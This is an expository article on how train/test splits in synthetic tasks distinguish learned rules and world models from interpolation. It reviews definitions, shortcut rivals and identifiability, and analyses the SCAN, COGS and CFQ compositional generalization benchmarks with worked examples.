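# Train/test splits that separate learned world models from interpolation in synthetic tasks

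## What a held-out test can show about a learned rule

A synthetic task is an artificial problem that researchers build to study how a neural network learns. The network might receive lists of legal moves in a board game, pairs of numbers to add, or routes through a street map, and it has to predict the next move, the total or the next turn. The data generator is the program that produces every example, together with the probability of each example. Researchers write the data generator, so they know the true rule and which examples are possible, and they decide which examples the network sees in training. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) uses synthetic data because it lets an experimenter fix the kind of task, its difficulty, the sampling and the division into training and validation data before running anything. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've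 Never Seen*, gives another reason to use synthetic tasks. The training text of large language models is so vast and opaque that, when a model gets a novel-looking question right, nobody can usually rule out that something similar was in the text.

Researchers typically train a small model on some of the examples and measure its accuracy on the rest. If accuracy is high, they often conclude that the model has learned the rule, but whether that follows depends on how they chose the test examples. A random split assigns examples to training or test by chance, so it tests the model in-distribution, on cases drawn with the same probabilities as the training data. A structured holdout removes a whole region, combination or class of cases from training and uses it as the test set, so the model is tested out-of-distribution, on cases drawn with different probabilities. The choice of split can reverse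 the result. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024), Hu, Tang and colleagues report language models that scored 100% on arithmetic after a random split and far less when a block of neighbouring problems was missing from training.

### World models and accuracy

Researchers usually want to establish that the network has a world model, meaning that it internally represents the states and rules behind the data and uses that representation to produce its outputs. "World model" also commonly means a system that predicts how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions, as in the survey *World Models* (2026). Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, leave actions aside and define only what it takes to represent the current state.

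Their definition starts from a world W, say the position on a game board, and an observation function α that turns the world into input data, say the list of moves so far. The network maps the input to internal activations by a function f₁, and the activations to an output by a function f₂. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g, applied to them, gives the same result as a simple description φ of the world itself:

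g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every state w.

The function g must be simple because, with no limit on g, an experimenter could compute the board from any activations that still encoded the move list, and would learn nothing about the network. In practice g is often a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a quantity such as a board position from a model's activations.

Li and colleagues then add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input, "emergent" if none could read it from the output, and "causal" if it affects the network's output. Researchers test causality with an intervention, editing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected from the claimed representation. In the note's example, a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews had a neuron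 that tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative continuations when the experimenters fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. Researchers have since used probes and interventions on Othello-GPT, a model of Othello moves, and on networks that do modular addition, where the "world" is only a pair of numbers and every term in the definition can be exact.

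This definition does not include accuracy. A program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the move sequence in a table, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to call that a model of the game. A held-out test shows only indirectly whether a program has a model. A table of the training sequences has no entry for a new sequence, so success on new sequences rules out the table. It does not rule out any method more flexible than a table, and of these, interpolation causes most of the trouble.

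### Two meanings of interpolation

In geometry, a prediction is interpolation if it is for a point inside the convex hull of the training points, and extrapolation if the point is outside. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points (in two dimensions, the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins). *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses this definition and notes that when data has high intrinsic dimension, a model has to extrapolate even if training and test cases come from the same distribution.

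Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that interpolation in this sense almost never happens above about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem about N points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of those points goes to zero if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, and to one if N is above it. At 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion points. They found a similar pattern in real images when they used the internal features of an image network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection to measure how many ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90% with 10 of the 512 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30.

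The convex-hull definition of extrapolation is sound geometry, but it is nearly useless for telling a learned rule from a simpler method, because it depends only on where the test point lies and not on how the program reaches its answer. A nearest-neighbour program, which copies the answer of the closest training example, would count as extrapolating on almost every photograph. The problem is worse for strings of zeros and ones. These are the corners of a cube, and no corner lies in the convex hull of the others, so every unseen string counts as extrapolation whatever the program does with it.

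Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the conclusion on other grounds. In networks that classified digits and small photographs, four to eight dimensions were enough to capture the last hidden layer without loss of accuracy, and most test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space. The more useful finding is that hull membership had no obvious relation to accuracy, but the networks were more likely to classify a test image correctly the closer it was to training examples.

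That points to the second sense, which is the one to use for synthetic tasks. Interpolation is answering a new case by its similarity to training cases, under a stated measure of similarity. The last part is essential. Gray observes that one could always design a representation in which a missing case sits among cases with the right answer, although whoever designs it must already know that answer. (Machine-learning papers also speak of an "interpolation regime", meaning that a model has zero error on its training data. That is a different matter.)

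### One missing cell in an addition table

Take the addition table for the numbers 0 to 9, a hundred cells in all, and remove the cell for 4 + 7. The cell to its left holds 4 + 6 = 10 and the cell to its right holds 4 + 8 = 12. Their average is 11, which is exactly right. The trick works for every interior cell, since

[(a + b − 1) + (a + b + 1)] / 2 = a + b.

The averaging method does not depend on what the plus sign means. It would work equally well for filling a gap in a list of bus fares that rise by a fixed amount per stop. If a neural network trained on the other 99 cells answers 11, its answer is no evidence that it has learned to add rather than to average.

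A correct 11 is still evidence against copying, since a method that copies the nearest cell would answer 10 or 12. Enlarging the hole makes copying less accurate but doesn't affect averaging. If a three-by-three block around 4 + 7 is removed, the nearest remaining cells in the row hold 9 and 13, and their average is still 11. Now suppose the table records only the last digit of each sum, and 4 + 6 is removed. Its neighbours hold 9 and 1, which average to 5, but the right answer is 0, so a hole of one cell is enough to make averaging fail. The size of a hole is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the task and the method the hole is meant to rule out.

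The table has another weakness, because the cell for 7 + 4 is still in the training data and a network that treats the two orders alike can reuse its answer. This is an equivalence leak, in which a test case looks new but has the same underlying state or function as a training case. Board games leak in the same way, because different orders of the same moves can reach the same position. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) formally define this leakage for tasks that chain simple functions such as sorting and filtering. Two chains are equivalent over a set of inputs if they return the same output for every input in the set, and the degree of leakage is the share of test chains that have an equivalent in training. They argue that "unseen" should mean a new mapping from inputs to outputs, whereas most benchmarks require only a new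 sequence of function names.

### Success refutes only the rivals that fail

The split is meant to defeat rival predictors, which are concrete methods that don't use the rule, such as averaging, copying, or a table of local heuristics. The network's success rules out a rival as the explanation if that rival fails the same test, but not if it would have passed too. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the use of language models to explain human choices. An evaluation that weaker alternatives could pass does not isolate the stronger claim, though no single study has to beat every conceivable alternative.

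Many rivals to the rule rely on a shortcut, a regularity that predicts the answer on the training distribution without being the rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example in which the rule accepts any string of one or more zeros followed by the same number of ones. If the training strings have at most four symbols, a program that accepts only 01 and 0011 makes no mistakes in training, but it wrongly rejects 000111. A test can expose a shortcut only if it includes cases where the shortcut and the rule give different answers.

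Experimenters can design a test so that a model relying on the statistics of tokens (the units of text it reads) will answer wrongly. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), particular tokens were paired with particular roles during training, and the test reversed the pairing. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed the reversed test when the pairing had been perfect in training, while models with a larger vocabulary passed it at every strength of pairing.

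*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) compares neural networks with rule-based and similarity-based models. In one example, colour alone decides an object's name. A learner sees a green diamond called "dax" and a purple diamond called "fep", and must then name a green circle. A rule learner and a similarity learner both choose "dax". In a second condition, the training set also includes a purple circle called "fep". The rule learner still goes by colour, but the similarity learner has conflicting evidence, because the green circle shares its colour with one example and its shape with another. The drop in accuracy between the two conditions measures reliance on similarity. On simulated data with two features, a linear classifier showed no drop and a Gaussian process, a standard similarity-based predictor, showed a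 large one. Neural networks fell in between, with larger networks closer to the Gaussian process. Measuring the size of the drop seems more informative than recording a pass or fail.

Researchers can sometimes work out, before training a model, which test inputs it could solve by pattern matching rather than by a learned rule. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define pattern matching as replacing one input fragment with another that gave the same results in shared contexts during training. An algorithm then lists every test input that such substitutions can connect to a training input. On inputs outside that list, their model's accuracy stayed at chance, about one in fifty.

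### When failure counts against the model

The 99 remaining cells of the addition table do not strictly determine the missing one, because a table that has 4 + 7 = 3 and agrees with addition everywhere else also fits them. Held-out answers are identifiable if the training data, together with stated assumptions, determine them. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and Nagler, 2026) makes the general point that infinitely many data-generating processes match the same training window to within a fixed tolerance and diverge without limit outside it. Choosing among them requires an assumption.

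Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a classifier of cats and dogs whose training photographs all happen to have a red top-left pixel. The classifier may have learned a rule that distinguishes cats from dogs, or one that does the same but swaps the two labels whenever the pixel is yellow. Both rules fit the training data equally well. They propose assuming sparsity, a preference for rules that depend on few features, which favours the rule that ignores the pixel.

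Real networks have preferences of their own, and these need not match the experimenter's. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, consider a majority vote among three voters, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each +1 or −1. Voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. The product (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is then zero on every training example, so adding any multiple of it to the correct formula changes nothing that training could detect. For some simple classes of network by proof, and for transformers by experiment, they found a tendency towards the formula with the least weight on terms that multiply many variables together. In this case that formula is

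(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2.

The learned rule is correct on all six combinations of votes that occur in training. For the held-out votes −1, −1, +1, it gives +1, although the majority is −1. It would be unfair to call this a failure to learn the majority rule, because that was one of many rules that fit the training data.

The same ambiguity shows up in trained models. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On strings with equal numbers but improper nesting, one group of models followed the counting rule, another followed the nesting rule, and a small group used only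 the first symbol. Both the counting rule and the nesting rule fit the training data, so the data give no reason to call one right and the other wrong. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, had already argued that a generalization test is fair only if the training data are sufficient to support the generalization being tested.

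Distance from the training data is a poor guide to whether the data determine the answer to a query. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) queried a synthetic wave-like function at points far from the training region. For a learner that had recovered the exact form of the rule, the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of these queries. Ensembles of neural networks answered the same queries confidently but wrongly.

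A fair test also needs coverage, the extent to which each elementary part of the task appears in training in the positions and contexts that the test uses. Hu and colleagues require at least that every token in the test occur somewhere in training. That can still be too little. If 7 appears in training only as the first number of a sum, a network may have had no chance to learn to read it as the second, and an error on 4 + 7 may have nothing to do with whether it learned addition. Pruthi and colleagues measure how large the gap in coverage is. For each position in a chain of functions, they compare how often each function occurs there in the test set and in the training set, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They average the result over positions and make a similar comparison for adjacent pairs of functions.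 A score of zero means that the frequencies match.

By these standards, a correct answer for the single missing cell, 4 + 7, is only weak evidence that the network learned addition, though a wrong answer would be strong evidence that it didn't. The other cells include nine with 4 as the first number and nine with 7 as the second, so the mild assumption that the table rises in even steps is enough to get 11.

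## SCAN, COGS and CFQ: holding out combinations of familiar words

A sentence that is new to a listener but made entirely of familiar words is like a missing cell in the addition table. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that people handle such sentences systematically. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", because the two sentences combine the same parts by the same rules. They argued that neural networks lack this ability and are therefore poor models of the mind.

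Whether a network can interpret a new combination depends on which combinations it has already seen, so the dispute turned to how to split the data for training and testing. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) cites Robert Hadley's 1994 criterion that a strongly systematic network can interpret a word in a grammatical role the word never had in training, even inside an embedded clause. Hadley reviewed the networks of the day and found none as systematic as people. Later researchers built benchmarks on his idea. These benchmarks keep every word in the training set but hold out certain combinations of words for testing. Success on such a test is usually called compositional generalization.

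### SCAN: commands and actions

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built a data generator called SCAN, which pairs commands in simplified English with sequences of actions. It has 13 input words and 6 actions, and its grammar yields exactly 20,910 commands, each with one correct answer. "Jump" means JUMP, and "jump left" means turn left, then jump. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat an action. "Around" makes the agent act after each of four quarter turns, and "opposite" makes it turn right round before acting. "And" joins two commands in order, while "after" puts the second one first. A model therefore has to translate

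jump around left after jump twice

into

JUMP JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and dominated machine translation at the time. The best variant's accuracy depended almost entirely on the train/test split.

| Split | What training left out | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% of commands, chosen by chance | 99.8% |
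| Length | all commands needing more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | all longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | all longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

A predictor could have come close to the 99.8% without mastering the grammar. It could split each command at "and" or "after" and look up the two halves in a table, which would require rules for those two words but none for "twice", "around" or "opposite". When Lake and Baroni cut the training set to 2% of all commands, accuracy on the rest was still about 54%, and with 4% it was about 93%. Even the 2% training set would have filled the table, because it contained every command without "and" or "after" that the test used, either alone or as half of a longer command, eight times on average.

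In the length split, the test commands needed between 24 and 48 actions, and nearly all the successes were at the short end of that range. Some of the errors came only from stopping too early. When the experimenters forced the best network to continue until its answer had the right length, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. With this help, it got about 96% of the 24-action commands right but only about 23% of the 48-action ones.

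In the famous "jump" split, the training data included every command for walking, running and looking, but only the bare command "jump", which made up about a tenth of training presentations. The network had to generalize from pairs like "walk" and "walk twice" to produce the right output for "jump twice", and it almost never did.

"Turn left" was much easier because the action LTURN occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", and the network was therefore trained to produce it in many different sequences. It was trained to produce JUMP only as a complete answer. This difference in coverage is in the outputs, so comparing only the commands would not reveal it. The network's activations fit this explanation. The internal vector for "run" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the one for "look" (1 means identical direction), but the closest neighbour of "jump" had a similarity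 of only 0.15, which suggests that the network did not represent "jump" like the other verbs.

The 90% for "turn left" is also less impressive than it looks. In the run that Lake and Baroni examined, all 45 errors were on commands that combined another instruction with "turn left" alone or with "turn left thrice". The network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", a mistake that someone who knew the rules would be unlikely to make.

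### Is one example of a word enough?

One objection to the "jump" split is that its training data do not determine the answers. The bare command "jump" is consistent with a language in which "jump" combines like "walk", and with one in which it never combines. Natural languages contain words with similar restrictions. Kim and Linzen mention "donate", which behaves like "give" in "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not in "Emma donated the museum the book". A learner who extended every pattern to every verb would make mistakes in English. SCAN's generator has no such exceptions, but the training data do not rule them out.

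Lake and Baroni anticipated the objection and added a few longer "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of them, accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3%, with 16 it was 77.8%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. They concluded that a lack of evidence that "jump" behaves like the other verbs was not the only reason the network failed. The gradual rise supports them, since a learner with a rule that covers all verbs should get nearly everything right after one or two examples. But the 1.2% also depended heavily on the experimenters' choice to leave all longer "jump" commands out of training. In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) made simple changes to the training distribution and got near-perfect results from standard networks on this kind of test. They say that earlier work had underestimated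 the networks.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied directly to Lake and Baroni, arguing that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) kept the task but held out combinations such as "jump around right", in which every word is familiar from many other commands, so failures can't be explained by the network having seen a word only once in training. According to the summary in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), these splits gave considerably more evidence of systematic generalization, though the experimenters still concluded that the networks had not learned compositionally.

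People can do something like the "jump" task. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave 25 people 14 examples of instructions in an invented language and asked them to carry out 10 new ones. They gave exactly the right sequence 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied. In about a quarter of their errors, they translated each word into exactly one symbol, as though every word were a name. So people bring assumptions to the task, which usually help and sometimes mislead. The networks of 2017 started with random weights and had only their training set and design to guide them. The human result shows that the intended generalization is natural for people, but not that the data support it for every learner.

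### COGS: new roles and new structures

SCAN covers a very small part of English. Kim and Linzen's benchmark, COGS, uses a wider range of English sentences and asks the network to translate each one into a logical form, a formula that records who did what to whom. For "Mia drew a cat" the formula is

draw.agent(x_1, Mia) AND draw.theme(x_1, x_3) AND cat(x_3).

The agent is whoever does the drawing, and the theme is what they draw. The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, so x_1 is the act of drawing and x_3 is the cat. The network has to reproduce the formula symbol for symbol.

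The COGS training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps. For instance, the word "hedgehog" occurs in only one training sentence, "A hedgehog ate the cake", where it is the subject. The test set uses it as an object, in sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test set covers 21 kinds of gap, with a thousand sentences for each.

Eighteen of these are lexical: the word and the sentence structure are both familiar, but training never puts that word in that structure. The other three are structural. In one, training includes phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and the test uses them as subjects ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two test deeper nesting, one of clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that...") and one of phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table..."). Training goes up to a nesting depth of 2, and the test covers depths 3 to 12.

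On new sentences from the training distribution, Kim and Linzen's models scored between 96% and 99%. On the generalization set, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) averaged 35%, and two kinds of recurrent network averaged 32% and 16%. Accuracy varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, with standard deviations of 6 to 8 points. Nearly all the correct answers were on lexical cases, and accuracy on the structural cases was zero or near zero. Training on a hundred examples of each held-out word instead of one greatly improved accuracy on the lexical cases but not on the structural ones.

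*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes lexical generalization in COGS as learning to fill fixed templates. That suggests a rival predictor: a program that puts words from a dictionary into the slots of stored sentence patterns. It could not build a new structure, but it could pass all 18 lexical cases and so score 18/21 overall, or about 86%. A published COGS score in the low eighties is therefore not enough to show that a model can build new structures.

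### CFQ: measuring how new the combinations are

In SCAN and COGS, researchers chose the gaps between training and test sets by hand. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) wanted a way to measure how much the combinations in a test set differ from those in the training set, and a procedure for making that difference large. Their dataset, CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The model must translate each question into a query in SPARQL, a database language. The generator has 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN, and records which rules produced each question.

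The atoms are the individual rules. The compounds are combinations of rules, defined as subgraphs of a diagram that shows how the rules for one question feed into each other. A good split, in their view, keeps the proportions of atoms nearly the same in training and test while making the compounds differ as much as possible. They illustrate this by a split with "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" in training, and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" in test. Every part of the test questions occurs equally often in training, but in different combinations.

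To compare the two sets, they use the Chernoff coefficient, a measure of overlap between probability distributions. If item k has probability p_k in training and q_k in the test, the coefficient is

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α · q_k^(1−α).

It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Divergence is one minus the coefficient. For atoms the exponent α is 0.5, which treats training and test alike:

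D_A = 1 − C_0.5(atoms in training ‖ atoms in test).

For compounds it is 0.1:

D_C = 1 − C_0.1(compounds in training ‖ compounds in test).

Because the exponent α is only 0.1, p_k^α is fairly close to 1 for any compound that is even slightly common in training, and exactly 0 for one that is absent. The compound divergence therefore depends mainly on whether a compound appears in training, and much less on how often.

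A small example shows how strong this effect is. Take ten training questions and ten test questions, each consisting of one question pattern ("Who...?" or "Did...?") and one verb ("direct" or "produce"). The patterns and verbs are the atoms, and the four possible pairings are the compounds. Film titles and names can be left aside. Two alternative training sets go with the same test set:

| Pairing | Training set A | Training set B | Test set |
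|---|---|---|---|
| Who + direct | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Did + produce | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Who + produce | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Did + direct | 0 | 1 | 4 |

In each of the three sets, every atom accounts for five of the twenty atom occurrences, so its probability is 0.25. The coefficient is 4 × (0.25^0.5 × 0.25^0.5) = 1, so the atom divergence is 0 for both training sets.

For the compounds in training set A, only the first two pairings contribute, because the other two have probability zero in training:

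C_0.1 = 2 × (0.5^0.1 × 0.1^0.9) ≈ 0.235, so D_C ≈ 0.77.

For training set B, all four contribute:

C_0.1 = 2 × (0.4^0.1 × 0.1^0.9) + 2 × (0.1^0.1 × 0.4^0.9) ≈ 0.926, so D_C ≈ 0.07.

Adding one example of each missing pairing removes almost all the divergence, even though the proportions in training and test are still nearly opposite. With an exponent of 0.5, the divergence would have fallen only from 0.55 to 0.20.

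The atom divergence would detect a different kind of imbalance. Suppose the two question patterns stay equally common, but "direct" occurs eight times and "produce" twice in training, while "direct" occurs twice and "produce" eight times in the test. The atom coefficient is then 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the atom divergence is 0.10. Keysers and colleagues allow at most 0.02, so they would reject this split.

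The real calculation also weights the compounds, because a small compound may occur almost exclusively inside one larger compound, and counting both would count the same thing twice. The more reliably some larger compound accompanies the small one, the less weight the small one gets. (The measure compares combinations of rules and not meanings, so "walk twice" and "walk and walk" in SCAN are different compounds although they have the same answer.)

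The greedy splitting procedure starts with empty training and test sets and adds one example at a time to one or the other, keeping their sizes in a fixed ratio. At each step it picks the example that brings the atom and compound divergences closest to their targets. It occasionally removes an example so that a bad early choice does not spoil the result. The first example is random, so different runs give different splits. A split that targets the highest compound divergence compatible with an atom divergence of at most 0.02 is called a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split.

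Some holdouts that sound demanding barely change the combinations a model has to deal with. On CFQ, the three published MCD splits have compound divergences of about 0.70, while a random split has 0.000. A split that puts longer queries in the test set has only 0.176, and one in which no query pattern occurs in both sets has 0.008.

Keysers and colleagues trained a recurrent network with attention and two kinds of transformer on about 96,000 questions for each split. The three models scored between 97.4% and 98.5% on a random split, but averaged between 14.9% and 18.9% on the MCD splits. Across a series of splits with intermediate compound divergence, accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. Divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11% to 22%. Accuracy on SCAN declined similarly, but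 stayed close to 100% until divergence reached about 0.2. *-CFQ* (2020) notes that the negative relation also holds for architectures designed for compositional generalization.

Kim and Linzen object that a split made by maximizing compound divergence may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference, and that COGS is stricter because its test combinations never occur in training. It is indeed hard to say in a sentence what a model that fails on CFQ has failed to learn. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) reports that a standard transformer scored 40% on the first MCD split, 10% on the second and 11% on the third, although the three have almost the same divergence. Divergence predicts average accuracy across many splits well, but it doesn't determine how hard a particular split will be, so researchers who use it should report more than one.

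### Gains from training details

Csordás and colleagues also showed that much of the early failure came from the training setup, not from an inability to combine words. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, the common practice of ending training when performance on a validation set no longer improves. Their validation set came from the training distribution, where accuracy soon approaches 100%, so training ended while generalization accuracy was still climbing. When Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, the transformer's score on COGS rose from 35% to 65%. With a few further changes, including a different scaling of the signals that encode each word's position, it reached 81%. The original setup was also so unstable that changing the random seed from 1 to 2 lowered its score to 2.5%.

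The new 81% score reflects no improvement on the structural cases. A later breakdown gives 95% on the lexical cases and zero on all three structural ones, about what the template-filling program would score.

SCAN's length split tests two things at once: producing longer outputs than those in training, and handling kinds of combination that training lacks. Transformers normally label each word with its absolute position, and they tend to learn that answers end at particular positions. Csordás and colleagues instead used relative positions, which represent how far apart two words are. On the original split, which limits training to commands of up to 22 actions, accuracy was still only 20%. When training included commands of up to 26 actions, one version of the model got every longer command right. The limit of 22 had removed some kinds of combination from training, and these made up 80% of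 the test set. The name "length split" is therefore misleading, because models fail on the original split partly due to these missing combinations.

Better training helped much less on CFQ than on COGS, raising mean accuracy on the MCD splits only from 19% to 20%. So careless training doesn't explain all the early failures.

The two groups disagree about how to choose training settings. Keysers and colleagues recommend using a random split. They argue that tuning a model on examples that resemble the test leaks information about the test into the settings, so the result shows only that the model can be made to generalize in that one way. Csordás and colleagues reply that every reasonable model scores about 100% on a random split, so the scores don't help researchers choose between models. They want a separate validation set for generalization, preferably easier than the final test. Both arguments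 seem sound but incomplete. A long, fixed training schedule avoids the worst of the problem, and later work on COGS adopted one.

### How the output format lowered scores

COGS is meant to test whether a network can work out a sentence's meaning, but it requires the network to output a formula, and one meaning can be written as many different formulas. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) rewrote the formulas without changing their meaning and found that the scores changed a great deal.

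The smallest change was to delete the "x" and the underscore in front of each number, which carry no information. This raised the transformer's score from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences that use a name as an object when training had shown the name only by itself. Wu and colleagues suspect that the lower score came from a strong bias toward writing "x" after a comma, learned from word statistics. In the training formulas, a comma precedes "x" 44,846 times and "Emma", the most common name, only 4,279 times.

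Wu and colleagues next looked at the nesting cases. Deeper nesting makes sentences longer, and longer sentences contain word positions, and therefore numbers, that were not in the training data. To separate length from depth, they joined existing training examples end to end, which produced long sequences without deeper nesting. Accuracy on deeper nesting then rose well above the best published results. Kim and Linzen had considered whether unfamiliar numbers were to blame and thought not, since only 0.5% of the errors on nested sentences had the right structure with the wrong numbers. In 90.3% of the errors, the network had stopped too early. That fits the later finding quite well, because one would expect a network never trained on long answers to stop too early.

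The hardest case was "The cake on the table burned", where a phrase that appears only in objects during training appears in the subject. All earlier models of this general type had scored about zero. The number in the formula is a word's position in the sentence, and objects come late, so these phrases had always appeared with high numbers in training. Wu and colleagues gave them a wider range of numbers by moving some objects to the front of the sentence and adding meaningless "um"s to other sentences. The transformer's score rose from 0% to 20.5%.

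They then added a different kind of sentence to the training set, such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", in which another sort of phrase modifies the subject. The transformer reached 24.7% and the recurrent network 54.9%. When the formula used the same label for both sorts of phrase, the scores rose to 82.7% and 88.7%. These results are the least convincing, because the training set now contained formulas with modified subjects, and in the easier version these formulas looked just like the ones the test required. They show that the networks could transfer a structure from one kind of phrase to another, but not that a network could have worked out the structure from objects alone.

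Wu and colleagues also doubt whether the original test was fair. A learner who sees such phrases only in objects might reasonably conclude that they belong only there, since languages treat subjects and objects differently. The test may therefore fail Geiger and colleagues' standard of fairness.

The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, gives each variable a random number, includes the longer examples and the "um"s, and accepts any answer that matches the correct one after a consistent renaming of variables. Scores fall once the numbers no longer follow the order of the words, so the old format had helped the networks in this respect, though it hindered them in others. On modified subjects, the recurrent network scores 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%.

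A change of format can also make a test too easy. Another group rewrote COGS without variables, and models did much better on it. Wu and colleagues point out that this version represents "A zebra needs to walk" as a zebra needing a zebra to walk, possibly a different one. Part of the difficulty disappeared because models no longer had to indicate that both mentions refer to the same zebra.

### Words the model already knew

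The COGS test with "hedgehog" depends on the word appearing only once in the network's training data, as a subject. This is true for a network trained only on COGS, but not for T5, a language model that Google had pretrained on about a trillion tokens of web text. That text must include many sentences with a hedgehog as the object. After further training on COGS, T5 scored about 83%.

A 2022 experiment measured the effect of this earlier exposure by replacing the held-out words with invented ones, such as "bahufowu", that a search had shown were absent from the pretraining text. T5's score dropped to between 64% and 69%. In a second version, the experimenters added new tokens to the model's vocabulary, each with a newly initialized vector. T5 then scored 32% at best, and about 6% with two other ways of choosing the initial vectors. Pretraining hurt a smaller T5 tested with new tokens, which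 scored 75% with no pretraining and 28% with the full amount. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and found the same pattern, with a drastic drop for pretrained models and none for models without pretraining.

A control in the 2022 experiment tested the new words in the same role that they had in training, where no recombination is necessary. With invented spellings, T5 scored between 70% and 78% on these sentences and between 74% and 80% on the lexical cases that did require recombination, so the unfamiliar word seems to have been the whole problem. With new tokens and the best choice of initial vectors, T5 scored 79% in the old role and 37% in the new one, which is a real failure to recombine. The 83% was inflated, but how much of it reflected an ability to combine words, rather than memory of the held-out combinations, depends on which of the two replacements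 one considers fairer.

Further evidence suggests that pretraining gives a model more than a memory of particular sentences. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, also did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results on the two benchmarks worse. Apparently, some of what a model learns about processing sequences transfers from one language to another, but not all kinds of sequences provide this benefit. This complicates train/test splits because a pretrained model's training set includes all its pretraining data, and the experimenter usually controls only the fine-tuning data.

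### Learning to learn new words

In 2023 Lake and Baroni returned to the "jump" split with a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. They train the network on a long series of small tasks, called episodes, and shuffle the meanings of the words in most of them. In one episode "walk" might mean JUMP instead of WALK, and "look" might mean turn right. The input includes ten worked examples, and the network has to infer the meanings from them to answer a new command. Because it can't rely on a stored meaning for any verb, it has to learn how to pick up a meaning and use it in a larger command. At test time the words have their normal meanings again, and one of the examples is always the bare command "jump".

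A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong, while the same kind of transformer trained with meta-learning got 0.22% wrong. Meta-learning also reduced errors on the splits that hold out combinations of familiar words, from 51.13% to 0.04% on commands with "around right" and from 100% to 0.06% on commands with "opposite right". On the lexical cases in COGS, errors fell from 6.08% to 0.87%.

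These results clearly refute the claim that a standard network cannot behave systematically. They are weaker evidence that a network can discover the rule from the data in the original split. To shuffle the meanings, Lake and Baroni had to decide which words are interchangeable. They grouped "jump" with "walk", "run", "look" and the two directions, and kept the meanings of "twice" and "around" fixed. This grouping supplies the assumption that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk", which the original training data lacked. The shuffling also fills the gap in coverage, since "walk twice" becomes "jump twice" in some episodes, usually with a different meaning. The network has therefore had plenty of practice with "jump" in longer commands before the test.

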